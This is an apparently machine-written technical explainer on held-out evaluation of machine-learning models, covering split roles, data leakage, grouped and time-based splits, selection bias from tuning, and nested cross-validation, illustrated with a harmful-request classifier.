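# Held-out evaluation of learned models: calibration splits, test splits and datasets seen in training

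## What a held-out score estimates and what each split is for

Held-out evaluation measures a learned model on examples that played no part in making it. A learned model, such as a spam filter or a language model, gets its behaviour from numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. A good fit to those examples is weak evidence that the model will do well on new ones. *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls the error on the training data the apparent error and warns that it is too optimistic. The usual remedy is to set some examples aside before training and score the model on those. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) credits this hold-out estimator to Devroye and Wagner (1979). Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test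 data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

Held-out evaluation is simple only when developers test one finished model once on one held-out set. In most projects, they train several versions of a model, pick one, convert its scores into probabilities and set an alarm level before reporting a result. Each of these steps needs data, so developers divide their data into several parts, called splits, and use each for a different purpose.

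Suppose a developer wants a classifier that flags harmful requests to a chatbot. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained language model (trains it further) on six public datasets, with each request labeled "harmful" or "benign". The developer keeps 1,500 examples from these datasets out of training for validation: 500 for choosing between versions, 500 for fitting the probabilities, and 500 benign ones for setting the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a request. Another 1,000 examples from the six datasets form the test split. The developer also sets aside two other datasets of requests and doesn't use them until the end.

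### The population error and its estimate

Write f for the finished model, X for a request and Y for its true label. The loss L is 1 when the model gets a request wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the quantity of interest as the average loss over the whole population of cases that the model will meet in use:

R(f) = E[ L(Y, f(X)) ]

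This is the population error. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has the whole population. With n held-out examples, the developer computes an average over those instead:

H(f) = (1/n) · Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

With this loss, H(f) is simply the share of the n examples that the model gets wrong, and accuracy is one minus that share. Two lines show why H(f) is a fair estimate of R(f):

E[H(f)] = (1/n) · Σ E[ L(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) ]

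E[H(f)] = (1/n) · n · R(f) = R(f)

The first line uses the fact that the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The second line replaces every term with R(f), which requires the examples to be held out. If f did not depend on example i, then example i is one more draw from the population, and the expected loss on it is R(f) by definition. The held-out score is therefore an unbiased estimate of R(f). It may be too high or too low on a particular held-out set, but these errors average to zero over repeated draws of the set.

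If the held-out examples help to shape f, the second line fails, because the model and the examples are no longer independent. For instance, a lookup table that stores the n held-out examples with their labels and outputs "benign" for everything else has zero held-out error, whatever its population error is. Weaker dependence distorts the estimate less, and it can arise without anyone training on the examples. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) considers a set of candidate models evaluated on the same validation split. The validation error of each candidate taken alone is unbiased. When the same errors are used to select the best candidate, that candidate's error is low partly by chance, and the amount due to chance is the selection bias.

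An unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. *Supervised Classification* points out that a test set of one example always gives an error rate of 0 or 1. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a language-model evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/1000), or 0.95 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors to each side) runs from about 88.1% to 91.9%.

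The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In the running example, an accuracy of 90% on the 500 examples used to choose a version has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the 1,000 test examples come evenly from the six datasets, each dataset contributes about 167, and a 90% score on one dataset has a standard error of 2.3 points. The developer can therefore estimate accuracy fairly precisely across the six datasets together, but much less precisely on any one of them.

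The formula also requires the examples to be independent of one another, which the two-line argument did not. Reading-comprehension tests often include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage tends to miss several of them at once. Allowing for this grouping doesn't change the average score, but on one such test, DROP, Miller found that it raised the standard error from the simple formula's 0.44 to 1.34.

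A test score can be used to estimate two different quantities. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed list of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the test's writers could have drawn other questions. Claims about new data concern generalized accuracy, so they need the wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, notes that some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

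### The order of work

The requirement that f not depend on the held-out examples turns into a schedule.

| Step | What the developer settles | Data for this step | In the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | The weights | Training split | Training splits of the six datasets |
| Choose | Which version to keep: learning rate, stopping point, prompt wording | Validation split, apart from the part for calibration | 500 examples |
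| Calibrate | The map from scores to probabilities, and the threshold | Calibration split | 500 examples for the map, 500 benign ones for the threshold |
| Freeze | That nothing will change any more | None | None |
| Test | The score to report | Test split | 1,000 examples, then the two further datasets |

The developer must not use data in one step that is reserved for a later step. Reusing data from an earlier step is allowed but often unwise. A model tends to be more confident on its training examples than on new ones, so training examples are poorly suited to calibration. The developer sets the threshold on benign examples alone, because the aim is to cap the false positive rate, the share of benign requests that the classifier wrongly flags, and harmful requests don't affect that rate.

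"Read" has a broad meaning here. Baygin and colleagues' list of operations that count as learning from data includes computing the averages used to normalise inputs, selecting features, deciding when to stop training, calibrating the model and setting the threshold. It also includes a person looking through the errors and changing something as a result, which is ordinary model selection on validation data but which they prohibit on test data. Unlike the table, they group the calibration split with training, but the test split is outside training either way.

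Developers commonly undo the freeze by retraining on all the data after a good test result, since more data usually makes a better model. Baygin and colleagues allow a refit on the training and validation data, but point out that nobody has independently assessed the refitted model unless another untouched test set exists. *Cross-validation* (2021) likewise states that the error estimate from a single split, and its standard error, are valid only for the model trained on the training part. The refitted model is probably no worse, but the test result doesn't show this. The old threshold may also no longer fit, because it was set using the old model's scores and the new model may score the same requests higher or lower.

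### Roles and file names

Public datasets usually come as files with names like "train", "validation" and "test". The names show how the dataset's makers intended the files to be used, but the two-line argument depends only on how a later developer used them, which the names can't show.

The EU's AI Act also defines each kind of data by its use. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters, validation data as data for evaluating the trained system and tuning its other settings, and testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. The article has no separate term for calibration data, so people could disagree about which category covers data used to fit a threshold.

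A split can serve a different role from the one its name suggests without anything going wrong. In *ALRA*, Quang, Quang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to match the output probabilities of a larger one (distillation) and scored them on nine public benchmarks. For five of these, they used the official test split, which has usable public labels. The other four (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and SocialIQA) have no such split, so they used the public validation split as the final test set. This left no separate validation file for HellaSwag and PIQA, so they used the labelled training file to compare design variants on those two benchmarks. For HellaSwag, that file has 39,905 examples, and the final test set has 10,042.

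The researchers could safely validate on the file called "train" because they never updated the small models' weights on labelled benchmark examples. They also reported the last checkpoint (saved state) of every training run instead of the best-scoring one, so the final scores didn't influence the choice of checkpoint. They described each split by the role it played, so readers can check all this.

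But clean splits don't make a small lead decisive. The new method, with the smaller of its two model sizes, averaged 36.62% over the nine benchmarks, against 35.68% for the strongest rival. Miller's formula, applied to the nine test sets, gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points. If the two averages were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the lead of 0.94 points would be roughly 1.6 standard errors. Both models answered the same questions, which should shrink that uncertainty somewhat. But the formula leaves out the variation between training runs with different random starts. Quang and colleagues did not measure that variation, so they claim no statistical significance for small differences.

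It is more dangerous when a test split comes to serve as a validation split. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) describes a recipe for building text classifiers out of short programs that a language model writes. Its authors developed the recipe on 11 datasets and based some of their decisions partly on test results, so those test splits became validation splits in practice. The paper labels the scores as development results and adds six more datasets, for which the authors finalized the programs before any run.

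### New examples, new datasets, new tasks

Those six extra datasets raise the question of how much to hold out, which the schedule leaves open. Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new when the model is in use, then choosing the split. There are roughly three sizes of holdout for these models.

The smallest consists of new examples from datasets that also supplied training data, such as the 1,000 test examples in the running example. These support a claim about further requests from the same six sources, in the same proportions and labelled by the same kind of annotator. Within those limits the claim is strong, because the two-line argument applies exactly.

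A larger holdout consists of whole datasets that other people collected from other places, with different ideas of what counts as harmful. The expectation in R(f) is then over a different population, and the mathematics does not relate the error on one population to the error on another, so the developer has to measure it using the two further datasets. These datasets are not used in fine-tuning, selection or calibration, but the developer often cannot find out whether they were in the language model's pretraining data.

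*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) divides its datasets this way, using ten for training, four for validation and eight unseen ones for testing. The training group includes ToxicChat, a dataset of messages to a chatbot. The test group includes WikiToxic, which also has two classes but takes its text from a different source. Separately named datasets can still share a source, as do the 70-class version of DBpedia in the training group and the 9-class version in the validation group.

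The number of datasets is also a sample size, and usually a very small one. Suppose the classifier scores 90% on one of the two further datasets and 78% on the other. Each figure may be precise for its own dataset. But as an estimate of accuracy on datasets of harmful requests in general, the average of 84% has a standard error of 6 points, and with only two observations the standard 95% interval extends about 76 points either way, so it excludes almost nothing. Even six datasets can be too few. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* reports that, with six, its preregistered test would pass a method truly equal to its rival only if the differences between the two had a standard deviation across datasets below about 0.61 points. The observed standard deviations ranged from 0.80 to 2.01. Two unseen datasets can therefore reveal that a classifier's performance doesn't carry over, and give its score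 on each, but they can't establish its accuracy on such datasets in general.

The largest holdout is a new task, or at least a new kind of case. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that monitors a language model during fine-tuning for signs that it is becoming broadly harmful. The researchers sorted eight fine-tuning datasets into six categories and refitted the detector without one entire category. The harmful advice category contains three datasets, which cover bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. Removing only the medical dataset would have left two similar ones in the training data, so the result would have measured performance on a new dataset of a familiar kind. With all three removed, performance depended heavily on which other data remained for calibration. When the researchers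 also removed a dataset about extreme sports, the detectors missed 68.0% of the dangerous checkpoints, pooled over four language models.

The running example has no holdout of this size. Its two additional datasets contain requests with the same two labels, so high scores on both would be no evidence that the classifier can judge, for instance, whether a chatbot's replies are harmful.

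## Dividing the data so that the splits are independent

The argument that a held-out score is unbiased assumes that each held-out example is a fresh draw from the population. A random split satisfies this assumption if the rows of the dataset are independent of one another, but often they aren't. Several rows may come from the same person or conversation, or one row may be a copy of another. A random split then puts related rows on both sides, so the model trains on rows closely related to the ones it is tested on, and its score is usually too high as an estimate of performance on new people or new conversations. The same problem can arise between any two splits, including the validation and calibration splits.

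### Rows that belong together

Suppose a dataset has 100 conversations, 50 harmful and 50 benign, with ten messages each. Every message has the same label as its conversation. The wording doesn't help predict the label, but each conversation has its own user name, and a model memorises the label for each name in its training data. For an unfamiliar name, it picks a label at random and uses it for the whole conversation.

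With a random division, 200 of the 1,000 messages go into the test split. A test message has an unfamiliar name only if the other nine messages of its conversation are in the test split too. The chance of that is about

0.2⁹ ≈ 0.0000005

so the expected accuracy is practically 100%. If the developer instead puts 20 whole conversations into the test split, every name there is unfamiliar and the expected accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin. Anyone who wants to use the model on new conversations needs the second number. The remedy is to give every row a group identifier and assign whole groups to splits.

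Real gaps are smaller but can still be large. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (Datta and Miranda Soberanis, 2026) compared dividing by recording with dividing by person on 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. It used cross-validation, which divides the data into parts called folds and tests on each fold after training on the others. The results were reported as AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With the same type of model and the same number of folds, AUC was 0.892 when the data were divided by recording and 0.693 when they were divided by person. The recordings contain some signal about the disease, but much less than 0.892 suggests.

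Datta and Miranda Soberanis's second dataset, used to predict disease severity, had about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients. Dividing the data by recording gave an R² (the share of variation that the predictions explain) of 0.106. Dividing by patient gave −0.065, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Age contributed most to the predictions, and it differs between patients but hardly varies within one patient's recordings. Datta and Miranda Soberanis infer that the apparent skill came largely from recognising patients.

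The effect isn't always this big. On leukemia images, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that a random split raised AUC by 0.039 for both models tested, which used fixed image features. The paper suggests that networks trained end to end could memorise more about each patient and show a larger gap, but it didn't test this.

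Datasets for safety classifiers also contain groups of related rows. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), 16 language models answer every adversarial question, so a question can appear 16 times or more, and the researchers keep all its rows in one partition. The resulting scores support claims about new questions but are weaker evidence about new attack techniques, because the same technique can still appear on both sides of the split. *BanglaShield* (2026), a safety classifier for Bangla, gives translations, rewordings and duplicates of a prompt one group identifier. Versions in Latin script and in mixed language go into the same split as the original. Keeping groups whole makes it harder to balance the splits by label and source, so the *BanglaShield* splits are only approximately balanced.

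Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes an activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe's data consisted of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe tended to give the test example the training example's label, which was wrong. At one layer, accuracy was 0.244, well below chance, but 0.56 when the researchers kept pairs together. A developer who chose a layer using the leaky scores could easily have chosen a bad one.

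Which group to keep within a single split depends on the claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns data with the same dependence. If a voice app trains on a patient's first month of recordings and then monitors the same patient, that patient can fairly appear in both the training and test data, but the test recordings should come later.

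### Data ordered in time

A developer who randomly divides requests collected from January to June will train a classifier on some June requests and test it on some from January. If a new trick for getting around a chatbot's safeguards spreads in June, the classifier will have trained on examples of it before the test. Once deployed, the classifier has to handle such tricks before anyone has labeled them. So the developer should train on the earlier data and test on the later data.

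If labels take time to settle, there should be a gap between the training and test periods. Suppose a request counts as harmful if moderators ban its sender within 14 days. The label of a request from 31 May then depends on events up to 14 June, so if the test period starts on 1 June, some training labels depend on events in the test period. Dropping the last 14 days of training data removes this overlap.

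A single cut by date tests the model on only one period. Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed in 2017 for financial data, tests on several. For example, in a 20-day price series where each day's label depends on prices over the next two days, the test fold might be days 9 to 12. The labels of days 7 and 8 depend on prices inside the fold, and the labels of days 11 and 12 depend on prices from days 13 and 14, so purging removes days 7, 8, 13 and 14 from training. An embargo then removes a little more data after the fold, in case the effects of test events linger. Because the training data still include days later than the test fold, purged cross-validation makes better use of scarce data but doesn't fully reproduce the conditions of predicting the future.

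The effect of splitting by time varies a lot. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared random and time-ordered splits with equal amounts of training data. On 14 datasets with real timestamps, random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average, but raised it on only 57% of the datasets. On a credit-card fraud dataset, the increase was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows and 0.013 in the full data. On 92 currency-price datasets, where Roth expected no effect, the average difference was −0.006. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain signals, reports that accuracy fell by about one point when test trials came from separate blocks of time. Most of the drop came from four tasks, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

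Intrusion detection data should be split by time, since a detector has to catch attacks that haven't happened yet. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated systems that turn a computer's activity log into a graph of programs, files and network connections and flag unusual programs. Their main data were four recordings of staged attacks from April 2018. For the Cadets recording, they trained on 2–5 and 7–9 April, validated on 6 and 10 April, and tested on 11–13 April. They used the validation attacks only to choose the checkpoint, and set the threshold at the highest score of any benign program in validation. They also switched off a step in one existing system that grouped the test scores before deciding which were suspicious, since a deployed detector has no access to future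 scores.

Training and validation days could interleave because there were too few attacks to keep the two in strict chronological order. In the Theia recording, the validation day came before the only training day. Neither split included the final period.

Under this protocol, a rule that raised an alarm for any program name or path not seen in training had a higher F1 than every learned system on all four recordings. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack programs found. On the Trace recording, the rule's F1 was 0.107, against 0.008 for the best learned system. Guerra and colleagues conclude that three of the four recordings give little evidence for preferring one learned architecture over another. On the fourth, called Theia, their own model Theseus ranked attack programs far better than the other learned systems did, and its F1 of 0.251 was close to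 the rule's 0.273.

These conclusions can't be attributed entirely to the protocol, because the researchers didn't run the same systems under a looser one. They also depend on the cautious threshold. On Theia, lowering it to 0.6 times its value would have raised Theseus's average F1 to 0.623, well above the list's. But that figure comes from trying thresholds on the test data, so it shows what the model could achieve with a better threshold, not what a developer would have got.

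### Exact and near duplicates

If a request appears twice, a random division can put one copy in the training split and the other in the test split. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect by copying 20% of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data. AUC rose by 0.015 on average over eight datasets. It rose by 0.026 for random forests, which can fit individual rows closely, and by 0.007 for logistic regression, which fits one simple formula to all the rows. Roth found the same pattern with six kinds of model, and at 10% duplication the effect was largest for unrestricted decision trees. Duplicates can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as inflate each score.

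Exact copies are easy to remove before dividing the data, but paraphrases are harder to find. *TAP* (2026) checks for them by converting each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and comparing 144 held-out prompts with 2,851 training prompts. Two held-out prompts had a similarity above 0.90 to at least one training prompt, while 78.5% had no similarity above 0.65 to any. The held-out result is therefore unlikely to be explained by memorised near-copies, though *TAP* acknowledges that the model may still benefit from patterns common to the whole benchmark. Any similarity cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so it's worth reading the closest pairs.

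If users send the same request thousands of times, a test set with duplicates removed includes it only once and no longer estimates accuracy on actual traffic. Keeping all copies in the same split instead preserves their weight. Neither method helps if a language model was pretrained on the test items, because that happened before the developer split the data.

### Steps fitted before the division

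Developers often process a dataset before training, and some of the processing steps are fitted to the data. The most dangerous ones use the labels. Datta and Miranda Soberanis had 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each of 59 people, and selected the 50 measurements that differed most between patients and healthy people. With so many measurements, some will match the diagnoses by chance. When the researchers used all 59 people for the selection, the chance matches also held for the people they later tested, and the AUC was 0.998, compared with 0.711 when they used only the training fold each time.

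They also tried selecting the measurements that varied most, without using the diagnoses, and found no inflation. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the main model performed at chance with those measurements either way and used none of them when fitted to the full data, so there was little for leakage to inflate.

Sharma and Roth give better evidence that label-free steps usually do little harm. Sharma found that rescaling columns, or filling gaps with each column's median, on all the data changed AUC by about 0.001 or less on average. Roth tested steps of this kind on up to 2,047 datasets and found no increase as large as 0.005. But selecting columns by their relation to the label raised AUC by 0.019 in Sharma's experiments, which added many columns of pure noise so that some would relate to the label by chance. In Roth's experiments, it raised AUC by 0.018 on datasets with more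 than one column per ten rows and by 0.001 on ordinary ones.

Sharma's largest effect, 0.024, came from replacing each category with the average label of its rows. If a category has two rows and one is in the test split, that row's own label makes up half of the average. The inflation was 0.059 with about two rows per category and 0.006 with fifty.

Oversampling balances a dataset by repeating examples of a rare class. If developers oversample before dividing the data, copies of the same example can end up on both sides of the split. In Roth's experiments, oversampling before the split raised AUC by an average of 0.247 with 50 rows and 0.069 with 2,000. A popular variant that blends neighbouring examples instead of copying them was no safer. The same risk arises when a developer uses a language model's paraphrases to enlarge a small dataset before dividing it.

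For all these steps, the developer divides the data first, fits each step on the training split, and applies it unchanged to the other splits. In cross-validation, the developer refits each step for every fold. This takes little extra work, so there is little reason to work out which steps would have been harmless. Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example in which rescaling on all the data raises accuracy from 82.5% to 88.3%, because the data come from four batches with different measurement levels and shares of positives. Roth and Sharma worked with tables of mostly independent rows, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text and images.

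### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found leakage in published work, affecting 294 papers in all, and sorted the errors into eight types.

| Family | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation | No test set | Reporting accuracy on the training examples |
| No clean separation | Preprocessing on all data | Oversampling before dividing |
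| No clean separation | Feature selection on all data | Choosing genes using every patient's diagnosis |
| No clean separation | Duplicates | The same record in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it |
| Wrong test distribution | Temporal leakage | Test data older than the training data |
| Wrong test distribution | Dependence between training and test | Images of one patient in both |
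| Wrong test distribution | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases of autism out of the test |

Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 41 papers documenting errors in 648 papers across 30 fields when it was last updated in May 2024. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in computer security found them in 22 of 30. The reviewers were looking for errors, so their counts don't give a rate for science as a whole. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers guess that the total is a vast underestimate. That seems plausible, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

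Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how leakage affects conclusions. They found 12 papers that tested on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. One had filled in missing values for training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used features that stood in for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did no better in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

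The newer studies by Roth and Sharma measure the size of each error instead of counting papers. Most of the average errors they report are a few hundredths of AUC or less. These are smaller than the errors in the civil-war case, but competing models often differ by about that much. The civil-war errors, like Sharma's duplicates, also inflated the scores of flexible models more, so a researcher can't assume that leakage cancels out when two models are tested on the same flawed split.

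### Fewer units, wider intervals

Grouping removes a false source of accuracy and also shows how little independent data there is. In the example with user names, the test split has 200 messages from 20 conversations. The model guesses once per conversation, so it gets all ten messages right or all ten wrong. The standard error is therefore √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or 11.2 percentage points. The simple formula, which treats the 200 messages as independent, gives √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or only 3.5 points.

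Most cases lie between these extremes. With G groups of m rows each, and a correlation ρ between the model's errors on two rows of the same group, the variance of an accuracy p is

p(1 − p)/(Gm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.2, the 20 conversations give a standard error of 5.9 points. Adding messages to the same conversations could never reduce it below 5.0, whereas doubling the number of conversations would reduce it to 4.2. So it's usually better to collect more groups than more rows per group.

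The developer rarely knows ρ, but can get an interval without it by resampling groups, a method called the cluster bootstrap. From the 20 test conversations, the developer draws 20 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then computes the accuracy over all messages in the drawn conversations, counting each message as many times as its conversation was drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the interval. Resampling single messages would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow.

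Datta and Miranda Soberanis resampled people in this way 2,000 times. Dividing the data by person lowered the AUC by 0.200, with a 95% interval from 0.087 to 0.330. The drop is clearly real, but with 32 people its size is quite uncertain. Sharma resampled datasets in the same way, because the 600 comparisons in the experiments used only eight datasets.

Repeating the division with other random groupings shows how much the result depends on a particular split, but the software needs to be checked to make sure the groupings actually differ. Datta and Miranda Soberanis shuffled the rows ten times before using GroupKFold, a common tool for grouped cross-validation, and found that it put the same people in the same folds every time. Results from such repeats can look stable only because the splits are identical.

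With very few groups, even the cluster bootstrap tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow. One of Baygin and colleagues' constructed examples has three medical centres with 200 examinations each. Leaving out one centre at a time gives accuracies of 89%, 80% and 61%, and they report that range instead of an interval. Similarly, when an outcome is rare, a test set may contain too few positive cases for a precise estimate. One of the civil-war papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on a test set with only 11 outbreaks of war, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the 95% interval at 0.66 to 0.95.

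## Choosing a version on validation data

With independent splits, the developer can train several versions of the classifier, score each on the 500 validation examples, and keep the one with the highest score. That score will usually overestimate the chosen version's accuracy on new requests. Each score is the version's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which 500 examples the developer drew, and a version is more likely to come first if its error is positive.

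### The size of the selection bias

The simplest case is k versions that are all equally good, with true accuracy p. On n validation examples, each score has a standard error σ = √(p(1 − p)/n). The score of version j is then roughly Sⱼ = p + σZⱼ, where Zⱼ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected best score is

E[max Sⱼ] = p + σ · mₖ, with mₖ = E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)]

If k versions all have true accuracy p and their sampling errors are independent, the highest validation accuracy is expected to exceed p by about σ · mₖ. This excess is the selection bias. Here σ is the standard error of each version's validation accuracy, and mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws. With a true accuracy of 80% and 500 validation examples, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. For 100 versions, mₖ is 2.51, so the best version is expected to score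 about 84.5% on the validation data.

| Versions compared | mₖ | Selection bias (points) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 81.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 82.8% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.8 | 85.8% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of versions, and a short argument shows why. For any positive number t,

exp(t · mₖ) ≤ E[exp(t · max Zⱼ)] ≤ Σ E[exp(t · Zⱼ)] = k · exp(t²/2)

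The first inequality holds because the exponential curve bends upwards (Jensen's inequality), and the second because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives mₖ ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), so

selection bias ≤ σ · √(2 ln k)

For 100 versions the bound is 5.4 points. Adding validation data reduces the bias much more effectively than trying fewer versions. Four times as many examples would halve the bias, while the developer would have to cut the number of versions from 100 to about six for the same reduction.

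The 4.5-point figure, unlike the bound, assumes that the versions make independent errors, but real versions are usually similar. Two classifiers fine-tuned from the same language model tend to fail on the same requests, so a set of examples that happens to be easy raises both scores and favours neither. If every pair of versions has errors with correlation ρ, the bias becomes √(1 − ρ) · σ · mₖ. With ρ = 0.75, it falls from 4.5 points to 2.2. On 8% of the requests, one of two such versions would be right and the other wrong, compared with 32% if their errors were independent.

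Versions usually differ in quality too. Suppose the true accuracies of 100 versions are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the measurement errors are independent with the same standard deviation. The best score is then expected to be 86.3%, but the version that achieved it has an expected true accuracy of 83.2%, so half of the apparent gain over 80% is real. The version with the highest true accuracy would be expected to have about 84.5%, so choosing by noisy scores loses about 1.3 points of true accuracy on average. A fresh test split corrects the inflated score but doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

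### What counts as a choice

Any decision that depends on held-out scores adds candidates. These decisions include the choice of hyperparameters (settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate), stopping time, checkpoint, prompt wording and the layer that feeds an activation probe. The options multiply, so five learning rates, ten checkpoints, four prompts and three random seeds make 600 versions, though many of them will be similar.

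Random seeds are easy to overlook because changing one doesn't feel like a design decision. If three seeds give equally good models with 80% accuracy, reporting the best of their scores on 500 examples inflates accuracy by up to 1.5 points. The average score is a better summary because it is what anyone repeating the recipe with a new seed should expect.

The design of the method is also a choice. A research group that tries 30 ideas on the same datasets and publishes the one that worked has selected from 30 candidates, even if the published method has no adjustable settings.

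### Measured effects of tuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, examined seven published collections of tuning runs. For each run, they checked whether any settings that had led on validation data earlier in the run did better on test data than the final choice. In about 60% of runs, none did. In about 10%, the final choice did worse on test data than the settings tried first. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning gained almost nothing on test data at any point.

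They also analysed 14,400 runs that each tried 500 random settings on small datasets. With 500 examples, a fifth of them used for validation, their regression gives a gap of about 5 points between validation and test accuracy for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For 500 equally good versions with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the formula gives 12 points. Similarity between versions probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers also retrained each chosen model on all the data before testing it, which would have narrowed the gap.

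Increasing the data from 500 to 5,000 examples roughly halved the odds that an earlier front-runner was better than the version finally chosen. Replacing the single validation split with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation, which gives steadier scores, cut those odds by almost 40%.

*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* gets steadier scores in a similar way. For each task, its recipe chooses among 113 candidate classifiers using the validation split and cross-fitted predictions on the training examples, each made by a classifier fitted without that example. This gives 1.5 to 9 times as many examples as the validation split alone. The recipe can also average all the candidates within one standard error of the best instead of using only the best one, and it did so in about two thirds of the runs with 512 labels.

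### Early stopping

A network that trains for too long starts to fit peculiarities of its training examples. Under early stopping, the developer measures the validation loss at regular intervals, saves a checkpoint each time, and ends the run when the loss has not improved for a set number of checks. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Choosing among 50 checkpoints inflates the validation score much less than choosing among 50 separate models would, because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights.

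Tuning hyperparameters for too long can also make a model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this with artificial data, for which they could compute the true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each by repeatedly adjusting its hyperparameters to lower the cross-validation error. That error kept falling, but the average true error was lowest after 30 to 40 adjustments and then rose.

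Having more hyperparameters made this worse. On 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier with one scale setting for all input features to a version with a separate setting for each. The flexible version could reproduce the simple one exactly, yet it had a significantly lower test error on only one dataset. On a heart disease dataset, it scored better on the tuning criterion but misclassified 22.8% of test cases, against 16.7% for the simple version.

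There is modest evidence that stopping the search early helps. Schneider and colleagues tested one stopping rule and found that it reduced the damage only slightly. They suggest that stopping too soon can miss settings that really are better, and that the rule relies on an estimate of cross-validation noise for which no unbiased formula exists.

### Nested cross-validation

With a few hundred examples, a developer may not be able to spare a separate test split. Ordinary cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing, but if the developer also uses it to choose the version, the winning score has the selection bias. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole choice inside each round of testing. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 100 candidate settings, it works as follows:

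1. Divide the data into five outer folds, keeping related rows together, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other four fifths into five inner folds. For each of the 100 settings, train on four inner folds and score on the fifth, rotate until each inner fold has served once, and average the five scores.
3. Take the settings with the best average and train a model with them on the full four fifths.
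4. Score this model once on the outer fold set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds, choosing the settings afresh each time, and average the five outer scores.

The examples in an outer fold don't influence the settings or weights of the model they test. The drawback is computing time. According to *RobustModelMaker* (2026), the inner search takes one training run for every combination of outer fold, inner fold and setting, here 5 × 5 × 100 = 2,500. This is easy for an activation probe, which takes seconds to fit, but rarely practical for a fine-tuned language model, where developers rely on a single validation split and a single test split instead.

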